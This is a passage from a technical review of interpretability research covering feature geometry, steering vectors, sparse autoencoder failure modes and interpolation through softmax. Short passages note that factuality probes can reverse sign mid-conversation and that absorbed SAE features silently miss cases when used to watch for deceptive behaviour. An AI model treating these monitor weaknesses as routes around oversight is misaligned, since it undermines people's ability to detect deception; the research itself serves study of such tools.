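h = ρ₁v₁(x) + ρ₂v₂(x) + …

ρᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present in the input x. The vector vᵢ(x) has length 1 and represents the feature's value, such as which year or which colour. If each vᵢ is constant, this is the original hypothesis. Otherwise, vᵢ varies with x within the feature's own subspace.

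The theory treats a concept as a set of values with distances between them. Years lie on a line, for example, and hues on a circle. It assumes that different values have different vectors and that the vector changes continuously with the value. It also assumes that, for nearby values, the cosine between their vectors depends only on the distance d between the values. For small d, this gives

cos ≈ 1 − c·d²

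where c is a positive constant. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos, which is about 2c·d², so the distance itself is about √(2c)·d. A longer path along the curve consists of many such short steps, each stretched by the same factor. Its length is therefore √(2c) times the distance between the values.

When a concept's values lie on a curve, the straight-line distance between two values can be shorter than the distance along the curve. If the dates of the year formed a circle of radius 1, then 1 January and 1 July would be about 2 apart in a straight line but about π apart along the circle. The cosine can therefore be misleading for distant values even when it is accurate for neighbours.

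Modell and colleagues tested the theory on whole-text embeddings as well as activations. They embedded the dates of the year with an OpenAI model, and distance along the resulting loop correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but their distances fitted the theory less well.

In GPT-2's activations, the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than early ones. Distances fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. They chose the scale after the simpler one had failed, so although it describes the data well, the high correlation is weak support for the theory.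 For the embeddings, they also had to keep only a few principal components, and the discarded ones often had clear structure of their own.

It isn't clear how common such curves are. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call them ubiquitous in language models, since many concepts, such as temperature, vary continuously. An SAE would have to cover each curve with several features, as with character counts. But Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multi-dimensional features, and couldn't tell whether few exist or their method missed others.

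### Storing order by magnitude

In all these cases, the length of a feature's vector indicates how strongly the feature is present. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports a different use of length in gated recurrent units, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running vector. When trained to memorise and repeat a sequence, the smallest networks stored the token at each position by magnitude instead of direction.

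A simplified version with two letters, each A or B, shows why this is a problem for linear methods. Suppose that the first letter contributes +1 for A and −1 for B, and the second contributes +0.1 or −0.1 along the same line:

| Sequence | Stored value |
|---|---|
| AA | 1.1 |
| AB | 0.9 |
| BA | −0.9 |
| BB | −1.1 |

A threshold at 0 distinguishes the first letter, but no single threshold distinguishes the second, because AB lies between AA and BA. To read the second letter, the network has to identify the first, subtract its contribution and read what remains. The researchers compare this arrangement to the layers of an onion.

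This case is harder than the circle because a larger subspace doesn't help. The stored value in the example is still a sum, but "the second letter is A" has neither a direction nor a subspace of its own. In the real networks too, any direction crosses several layers of the onion.

The evidence comes from small networks trained on one artificial task. Networks with hidden states of 48 or 64 dimensions used only magnitude to separate positions. Those with 128, 512 or 1,024 dimensions learned a separate linear subspace for each position, though these networks were also compatible with an onion-like mechanism. A shortage of dimensions may therefore cause networks to rely on magnitude. Lee and colleagues list no case of this kind in a large language model.

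### Why steering works for some behaviours and not others

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it should work best when the offset for a behaviour is nearly constant. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. The steering vector was the average, over questions, of the difference between the activations for an answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. Earlier work had found that such vectors succeed on average for many behaviours but have little effect on some answers and push others the wrong way.

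Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose individual differences had high cosine similarity with the average difference, and for those whose two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

The correlation supports this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the differences can point in different directions for other reasons. A set of questions might mix several behaviours, or the answers might differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour. Low agreement between the differences also doesn't rule out a linear readout. In the earlier example of two English sentences and their translations, the offsets have cosines of only 0.03 and 0.47 with their average, yet a linear probe separates the languages perfectly.

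Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This counts against the idea that each behaviour has a single steering direction, unless the vectors share a component that produces the effect and differ only in parts that hardly affect the output.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

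In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each with both possible answers, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the answer to tell factual answers from false ones.

The probe worked well on new questions when no conversation came before them. The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. After this, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. It may have learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the true one. To rule out this simple version of the problem, the researchers trained a new probe that also had to work on opposite day.

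The new probe still reversed in other conversations. In one, the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness, and in another it appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras and eventually call itself a god. The researchers had placed both conversations, neither written by Gemma, before the questions. The probe's readings reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly stable for general science questions. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%.

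When the conversation was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. They changed much less after science fiction stories. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suggest that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 12B and almost absent in the 4B version.

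The effect of steering could also reverse. In a separate test, the researchers found a direction that normally made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, steering along this direction made the model less likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but it worked roughly as expected after the conversation about consciousness. This test used activations from just before the answer, so it doesn't show that the model relies on the directions found by the factuality probe.

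A defender of linear representations could reply that the concept was misnamed, as with black and white discs in the Othello experiment. If the direction represents "fits the current role" instead of "is true", its meaning may never have changed. The reversed readings still separate true answers from false ones, but with the opposite sign. However, someone using the probe to detect false statements wouldn't know when the sign had changed. The usual interpretation of SAE features also assumes stable meanings, so their labels could mislead in the same way.

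### Which versions of the hypothesis do these cases damage?

The strong hypothesis, that every concept is a single direction, fails if "day of the week" counts as one concept. These cases don't affect the weak hypothesis, and they count against the more specific versions to varying degrees.

| Case | Version it damages | What can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for weekdays and months | Constant offsets; one direction per concept | Linear readout of each day or month; a sum with a small subspace for the concept |
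| Helices for numbers | One direction per concept | Single directions for some properties, such as evenness; a sum with a subspace of up to nine dimensions |
| Curve for character counts | One direction per concept | Accurate linear readout; a sum with a subspace of about six dimensions |
| Order stored by magnitude in small recurrent networks | Linear readout; a separate subspace for each position | Readout by a non-linear method |
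| Behaviours that are hard to steer | Constant offsets | Linear readout, in some cases |
| Factuality readings that reverse | A fixed readout for all contexts | Linear readout within one context |

The additive version can accommodate the circles, helices and curves if it uses subspaces instead of single directions, but this makes it harder to refute. Any 150 vectors fit in a subspace of 150 dimensions, so the claim is informative only if the subspace has far fewer dimensions than there are vectors. The six-dimensional subspace for 150 character counts meets that condition. The studies of steering and factuality don't identify a small subspace in which the concept behaves consistently, so they don't yet support the subspace version either.

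## Do sparse autoencoders recover the model's own concepts?

An SAE can have features with clear meanings and still divide up an activation differently from the model. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the model's "true features". According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), this would require the list of features to be unique (there is only one such list), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (no feature is a combination of others). SAEs trained on language models have so far met none of these conditions.

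### Features with holes in them

Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones, does little harm on its own. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone looking for tokens starting with either needs both features, but both are easy to find.

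Absorption is worse, because a feature stays inactive on some tokens that fit its label. In another SAE for the same model, one feature seems to detect tokens that start with S, but it doesn't activate on "short". The model can spell "short", and a linear probe correctly identifies its first letter. A feature for the word "short" activates instead. This feature's cosine with the "starts with S" probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the first feature's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as the first feature usually does.

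Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty causes this, as it does with "comma" and "punctuation mark". Suppose p is the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, and the activation for "short" is p + c. An SAE with one feature for p and another for c must activate both at strength 1, so the L1 sum is 2. But if its "short" feature has the direction (p + c)/√2, that feature alone reconstructs exactly the same vector at strength √2, or about 1.41. The "starts with S" feature must then stay off for "short", or the SAE would count p twice.

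Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Every concept in this test was a single direction and there was no superposition, so SAEs can fail even when the linear representation hypothesis is true.

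The researchers found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active features. They studied only the first letters of words, but training encourages absorption wherever one concept implies another. The Matryoshka design is meant to reduce absorption, but unless the problem is fully solved, someone who uses a feature to watch for deceptive behaviour can't tell which cases it misses.

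### The same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by dictionary direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

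By this measure, two SAEs for Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 features, shared 30%. Training more SAEs raised the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Shared features had better labels on average, but each training run evidently misses some interpretable features that another run finds. Rare features were the least likely to reappear, as Papadimitriou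 and colleagues also found with image and text embeddings.

The SAEs were more alike with longer training and less alike with larger dictionaries. SAEs with the older L1 penalty were more alike than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 reported that over 90% of features were shared. Shared features aren't necessarily correct, because if the sparsity penalty rewards absorbing "starts with S" into "short", every run may learn the same misleading pair of features.

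### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by moving features from one to another, which they call stitching. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account by Bussmann and Leask, reports that 657 of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every feature in an SAE half the size. Adding these features to the smaller SAE one at a time reduced its error in 628 cases, so those features carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", while the closest feature in the smaller SAE responded to "suggest", "note" and "report". Most of the other 879 features increased the error, because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already represented.

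The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete, but the larger one isn't simply better. Suppose a network's inputs are shapes in three colours and three forms. Six features can describe every input, with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, only one is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine even if the network represents colour and form separately.

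Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine several concepts by training a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The Einstein direction therefore overlaps with more general ones, but the model may still use it as a unit, since later layers could respond to the whole combination.

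Larger dictionaries also leave part of each activation unexplained. In Bussmann and Leask's series for GPT-2, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, while the number of active features stayed between 35 and 44. The first doubling of the dictionary reduced the error by 0.50 and the last by only 0.07. This fits the limit on error in Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4. Any concept stored in the unexplained part has no feature, even if it affects the model's output.

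### Random networks get good scores too

If the usual scores for SAEs measure what a model has learned, they should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, trained TopK SAEs on the activations, and had a language model label 100 features from each SAE. The language model then used each label to judge whether the marked parts of a text were where the feature was active.

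In many settings, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave the same token a new random vector each time it appeared.

A random network can score well because it still gives the same token similar activations in different places. An SAE can learn a feature for "bridge" from these activations, and a labelling model will describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Training therefore changes the features in a way that the label score doesn't measure.

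In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In their main comparison on Gemma 2 2B, they constrained each dictionary direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
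| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a single feature in detecting a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These directions are only partly random, because training can still move them towards real concepts. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept that was originally at right angles to it. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so this leaves a lot of room to learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell to about 0.6, but a single feature still detected known concepts about as well as in an ordinary SAE. Among 73,728 features, some will match a given concept by chance, particularly as the encoder could still learn when to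 activate each one.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about two-thirds of the variance.

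The test is harsher than most real settings. The typical cosine between directions in 100 dimensions is 0.1, so 20 active features shift the reading of an absent one by around 0.45 (√20 × 0.1). With over 3,000 absent features, dozens will read above 1, the typical strength of a feature that is present. The percentages therefore don't carry over to language models. But the BatchTopK result shows that an SAE can rebuild most of a vector from the wrong directions, even when another design can find the right ones.

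### Comparisons with simpler methods

Korznikov and colleagues cite several other negative results from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs generalised poorly in probing tasks. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues reported that even simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on practical tasks.

Chanin and colleagues tested how well linear probes and SAE features identify a word's first letter. For each letter, they compared a probe with the SAE feature closest to it. No SAE matched the probes' average score. SAEs with few active features gave few false alarms but missed many words. Those with many active features missed fewer words but gave more false alarms.

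The comparison favours the probe because it learns from labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE has to find the concept without labels. A feature can do worse than a probe and still be meaningful. But if an SAE had isolated the direction that the model uses for "starts with S", that one feature should do about as well as the probe.

### Two defences of the features

Sun and colleagues offer a partial defence, based on features that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Such features looked like a fault in training, since SAEs are supposed to be sparse. When the researchers removed these features' subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no features of this kind. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect, so the SAE was responding to something in the activations.

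Many of these features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Feature strengths in an SAE can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along one line. The number of features is therefore not a reliable count of the model's concepts, even when the features reflect something real.

The other defence is that SAEs don't need to find the model's own units to be useful. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". This is reasonable for search, where a feature only has to help find the right documents. It's less helpful to someone who wants to know how the model represents a concept.

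### Concepts as shapes

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that SAEs preserve many of the model's concepts but break them into pieces. Much like Modell and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of points, each taken from a different shape. Each shape represents a concept, such as temperature, and the point's position on it gives the concept's value for that input. Only a few shapes contribute to any one activation, and each lies in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the activation. The researchers use this as a working model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

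Suppose the dates of the year form a circle in a plane, far enough from zero that both coordinates are always positive. An SAE could represent it in three ways:

- In capture, two features act as the axes of the plane. Both are active for every date, and their strengths give its position.
- In shattering, each feature covers a separate stretch of the circle. There might be twelve, one for each month, with only one active at a time.
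- In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches. There might be 50, with six active on any date, and the active group changes gradually through the year.

All three can rebuild the circle accurately, but only capture keeps it together as one small group of features.

### When a small group is guaranteed to work

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under certain conditions. Suppose a shape lies in k dimensions, and some k directions in the dictionary span exactly those dimensions. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring signs, between any two directions in the dictionary. If the SAE rebuilds every point of the shape to within a small error λ, and

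μ < 1/(2k − 1)

then those k features alone rebuild every point with an error at most proportional to λ. The limit on μ, called incoherence, prevents other directions from imitating the group. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. For a curve in six dimensions, like the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it's 1/11, or about 0.09.

Trained dictionaries are unlikely to meet this condition. Seven directions spread evenly around a circle, one for each weekday, have cosines of 0.62 between neighbours, almost twice the limit for a plane. The proof also replaces the encoder with a step-by-step search for the best features and allows features to have negative strengths. An ordinary SAE uses ReLU, which doesn't allow negative strengths, so it needs at least three directions for a circle centred on zero. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect capture in practice, though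 it shows that capture is possible.

### From artificial shapes to Llama

The researchers first tested the idea on synthetic shapes. They made six versions each of eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) and placed the 48 shapes at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each input was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million such inputs, varying k, the number of active features, from 3 to 25. To measure how well an SAE captured a shape, they chose the few dictionary directions that best matched it and checked how well those features alone rebuilt it.

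Capture was best near k = 4. With fewer active features, the SAE shattered the shapes, and with many more it diluted them. Even the best result must have been partial, because the shapes need one to four dimensions each, so four of them together need about ten active features on average.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE (ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and most of the SAEs explained about 85% of the variance or more. The concepts tested included temperature, age, colour, weekdays and years. On average across concepts and SAE types, the variance explained kept rising as they added features, and levelled off only well beyond the number of dimensions each shape needed. They conclude that current SAEs dilute concepts.

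Each feature covered only part of a shape. Among the features for calendar years, some were active for years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. Someone who looked at a single last-digit feature might label it "years ending in 7" and not realise that it belonged to a representation of time.

This account could explain why SAEs trained on the same data differ, since a curve can be divided up in many equally good ways. When the researchers compared SAEs of different types, individual dictionary directions matched poorly but the patterns of activity along a given shape matched well, which supports the account. It could also explain why steering with one feature is unreliable, because moving in a straight line along that feature's direction leaves the curve. But a feature for country names in court citations doesn't look like a piece of a continuous shape,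 and the researchers didn't measure how much of the disagreement between training runs comes from curves.

Splitting a concept into several features isn't always a fault, either. Bussmann and Leask report that a single weekday feature in their smallest GPT-2 dictionary split into features for individual days in a dictionary of 49,152 features. If Gupta and colleagues are right that Llama represents weekdays as seven separate states, seven features describe them better than two axes do.

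### Finding the pieces that belong together

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in GPT-2 by grouping dictionary directions with high cosine similarity. This can fail for other shapes, because two features that together span a plane can be at right angles, as unrelated features can be. Features for distant parts of a curve can also point in unrelated directions.

Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active. Simple counts of how often two features are active together can mislead, because a very common feature is active alongside everything, and two features may occur together only because both suit the same topic. The researchers therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They set sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and model the probability of each pattern s as

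p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. hᵢ accounts for how common feature i is, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j after accounting for all the others. The links within a group are positive in capture, because its features are active together, and negative in shattering, because one feature's activity rules out the others. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative links.

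The method groups features with strong positive or negative links, then checks whether the activation strengths within each group vary in only a few dimensions. The check is necessary because some features, such as those for English and French, are also mutually exclusive but aren't parts of a curve.

The researchers compared ways of measuring similarity on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising links separated the three concepts clearly, but cosines between dictionary directions did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, worked about as well, so this small test doesn't show that the more complicated Ising model is needed. When the researchers applied the Ising method to a whole BatchTopK dictionary without labels, they found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they hadn't been looking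 for, which represents the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They call such grouping a workaround because it can't fully undo the mixing in a diluted dictionary.

### Every encoder assumes a geometry

The features an SAE finds also depend on which regions its encoder can separate, a point Bhalla and colleagues credit to Hindupur and colleagues (2025). A ReLU feature is active (above zero) only on one side of a flat boundary. If temperatures lay along a straight line, one feature could detect "hot" and another "cold", but none could be active only for "mild". A "mild" feature would be possible if temperatures lay along an arc, because a flat boundary could separate the middle from both ends.

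TopK chooses the active features by comparing their readings. If the encoder has no added constants, doubling a vector's length doubles every reading and leaves their order unchanged, so the choice depends only on the vector's direction. Such an encoder would activate the same features for two inputs that differ only in length, as some inputs did in the small recurrent networks. Bhalla and colleagues saw signs of these assumptions in the weekday activations, which TopK SAEs divided by angle and L1 SAEs divided with flat boundaries.

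Other designs treat dictionary entries as points instead of directions, and rebuild a vector as a weighted average of nearby points. They suit a single curved shape, but work badly when several concepts are present at once, because each point then has to represent a particular combination of concepts. Covering every combination of the seven days of the week and twelve months takes 19 directions, but 84 points. In the Llama tests, one SAE of this type explained only about 62% of the variance.

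### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

A few feature directions can closely approximate a curve, even one with no preferred directions, such as a circle. For example, a dictionary could have seven directions spaced evenly around a continuous circle of radius 1, centred on zero. If two neighbouring features can be active together, they reconstruct every point exactly. If only one can be active, the squared error at an angle θ from the nearest direction is sin²θ. This error is largest halfway between two directions, about 26 degrees from each, and averages 0.065 over the circle. Seven features, with one active at a time, therefore explain about 94% of the variance.

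A linear dictionary's good reconstruction score, even with clear labels for the seven features, doesn't establish that the model has seven concepts, each with its own direction. It would be better to check whether real activations also fall between the seven directions, and whether new training runs find the same seven. If the activations form a continuous circle, rotating all seven directions by the same angle leaves the score unchanged, so different runs could find different sets.

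## What does linearity predict about the points between two embeddings?

If two embeddings are sums of feature directions, as the additive version of the hypothesis claims, simple algebra gives the features of every point on the line between them. The meaning of those points is harder to determine because it depends on what takes them as input.

### How features change along the line

Suppose that embedding a has feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and embedding b has strengths g₁, g₂ and so on, for the same directions w₁, w₂ and so on. The formula for linear interpolation then becomes

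x(t) = (1 − t)a + tb = [(1 − t)f₁ + t·g₁]w₁ + [(1 − t)f₂ + t·g₂]w₂ + …

A feature that is equally strong in a and b keeps that strength at every point between them. A feature present only in a weakens in proportion to t, and one present only in b strengthens in proportion to t. A feature absent from both never appears.

For example, the endpoints could be the embeddings of "black dog" and "white dog", with one feature each for dog, black and white. If the three feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the endpoints are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The straight path between them is (1, 1 − t, t), with t going from 0 to 1, and its midpoint is (1, 0.5, 0.5).

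The midpoint has length 1.22, compared with 1.41 at the ends. The loss comes entirely from the colours, since "dog" stays at 1. Spherical interpolation would restore the length by scaling up the whole vector to about (1.15, 0.58, 0.58), which raises "dog" above 1, its value at both ends.

The algebra doesn't determine what (1, 0.5, 0.5) describes. It could be a grey dog, a dog with black and white patches, or a dog that is either black or white. A model might also represent these dogs at points off the line. If it gives a patched dog both colours at full strength, the vector is (1, 1, 1), whereas the two colour strengths on the line always add up to 1. Grey might have its own feature, which would be zero everywhere on the line.

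Superposition makes the features at the midpoint slightly harder to read. Suppose each endpoint has 32 features at strength 1, they share none, and the typical cosine between directions is 0.031, as in 1,024 dimensions. At each endpoint, interference shifts a feature's reading by about 0.18 (√32 × 0.031). The midpoint has 64 features at half strength, and the shift is about 0.12. Feature strength halves while interference falls by less than a third, so the ratio of strength to interference drops from about 5.7 to 4.

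A linear probe can't test the prediction. Its reading at x(t) is

w · x(t) + c = (1 − t)(w · a + c) + t(w · b + c)

A linear probe's reading changes at a constant rate along the straight line between two embeddings. This is true for any probe weights w, including random ones, whether or not concepts are directions, so a steady change is not evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Evidence has to come from something nonlinear, such as a generator's output.

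### One path, three encoders

An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, and different encoders produce different feature activations along the same path. The table shows the activations from three encoders between "black dog" and "white dog", assuming each encoder row equals the matching feature direction and the biases are zero.

| t | Strengths (dog, black, white) | ReLU | TopK, k = 2 | Threshold of 0.6 |
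|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, 0.8, 0.2) | dog, black, white | dog, black | dog, black |
| 0.45 | (1, 0.55, 0.45) | dog, black, white | dog, black | dog |
| 0.55 | (1, 0.45, 0.55) | dog, black, white | dog, white | dog |
| 0.8 | (1, 0.2, 0.8) | dog, black, white | dog, white | dog, white |

Judged by its active features, the same path can look smooth, abrupt or partly empty, depending on the SAE. With a ReLU encoder, the colour features change gradually. With TopK, the active colour feature switches suddenly at t = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, as in a JumpReLU encoder, neither colour feature is active between t = 0.4 and t = 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would make both active over that range.

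*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU feature switches on at a flat boundary. A straight line crosses such a boundary at most once, so a feature that is active at both ends of the line is active all the way along it, and one that is inactive at both ends never switches on. The same is true of a trained BatchTopK encoder because it uses a fixed threshold. An ordinary TopK feature is active in a union of unbounded pyramids, and a line can leave this region and come back.

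*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a TopK feature that is active at two points but not between them. The same happens in the dog example if "dog" has a strength of only 0.4. At both ends, TopK with k = 2 keeps "dog" and one colour. Between t = 0.4 and t = 0.6, both colours are stronger than 0.4, so it keeps black and white and drops "dog", even though the strength of "dog" never changed. The opposite happens if "dog" has a strength of 0.6 and k is 1. The encoder then keeps only a colour at each end and only "dog" in the middle.

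ReLU readings are more stable, but this stability is a property of the encoder and is weak evidence about the midpoint itself. Any group of ReLU features that are all active at two points must also be active everywhere on the line between them, even where no real input lies. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limits which concepts such a group can isolate. For example, if an input that isn't a dog lies on the line between two dogs, any group of ReLU features that are all active for every dog will also be active for that input.

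### When the vector feeds a softmax

A language model's last layer scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and the context's vector. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. No other layers intervene, so we can calculate the effect of interpolation exactly.

The difference between two tokens' scores is linear in the context's vector, so if "cat" scores higher than every other token at two context vectors, it also does at every point on the line segment between them. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) proves the same for classifiers. At the last layer, every point between two members of a class is also in that class.

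Earlier layers offer no such guarantee, because the layers after them are nonlinear. To test them, Tětková and colleagues took pairs of inputs that a network had assigned to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations, and ran each point through the rest of the network. They found that class regions were approximately convex (points between two members mostly stayed inside) in models of images, text, audio and other data, and that fine-tuning generally made them more convex. However, the test can't detect whether a point is meaningless, because a classifier has to pick a class from its list for every vector, even one that resembles no real input.

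When the endpoints favour different tokens, the result is less obvious. The exponential of a weighted average of scores is a product of powers, so the probability of token y along the line is

P_t(y) ∝ P₀(y)^(1 − t) × P₁(y)^t

At the midpoint, each probability is the geometric mean √(P₀(y)P₁(y)), rescaled so that they add up to 1. Statisticians already knew this path from methods that move from one distribution to another in small steps. *Annealed Importance Sampling with q-Paths* (2020) describes it as an average of log-probabilities. *Variational Representations of Annealing Paths* (2022) shows that the path is a straight line in the parameters for any exponential family, including softmax distributions.

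Suppose one context gives "Paris", "Berlin" and "the" probabilities of 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39, and another gives them 0.01, 0.60 and 0.39. The geometric mean is about 0.077 for each city and 0.39 for "the". After rescaling, "the" has a probability of 0.72 and each city has 0.14. The probability of "the" nearly doubles, even though the contexts agree on it, because the geometric mean lowers the combined probability of the cities, on which they disagree.

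"The" is the most likely word from about t = 0.11 to t = 0.89, not just at the midpoint. Sampling it would be harmless here, since it only postpones the choice of a city. But an irrelevant word can rise in the same way. If each context gives its own city 98.999%, the other city 0.001% and some irrelevant word 1%, the irrelevant word reaches 61% at the midpoint, because both contexts give it a much higher probability than they give the other's city.

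### Averaging the predictions instead

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) compares the straight line with another path, called dual interpolation. A context vector's dual coordinates are the average of all the token vectors, weighted by each token's probability in that context. Dual interpolation follows the straight line between the two contexts' averages and finds the context vector that produces each point on it.

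The result is the ordinary average of the two distributions, as long as the model can represent it. In the example, the midpoint gives each city about 0.31 and leaves "the" at 0.39. Otherwise, dual interpolation gives the closest distribution that the model can represent. A model with about 262,000 tokens and vectors of about 2,000 numbers, as in the experiments below, can't represent every distribution over its tokens.

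The two paths minimise different errors. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution serves as a substitute for another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over y of P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) )

KL(P ‖ Q) is large when P gives a high probability to something that Q makes nearly impossible. The straight line minimises a weighted sum of KL(P_t ‖ P₀) and KL(P_t ‖ P₁), so it gives little probability to tokens that either endpoint makes unlikely. Dual interpolation minimises the same sum with the arguments reversed, KL(P₀ ‖ P_t) and KL(P₁ ‖ P_t), so it gives some probability to every token that either endpoint makes likely. Park and colleagues compare the straight line to the logical operator AND, and the dual path to OR.

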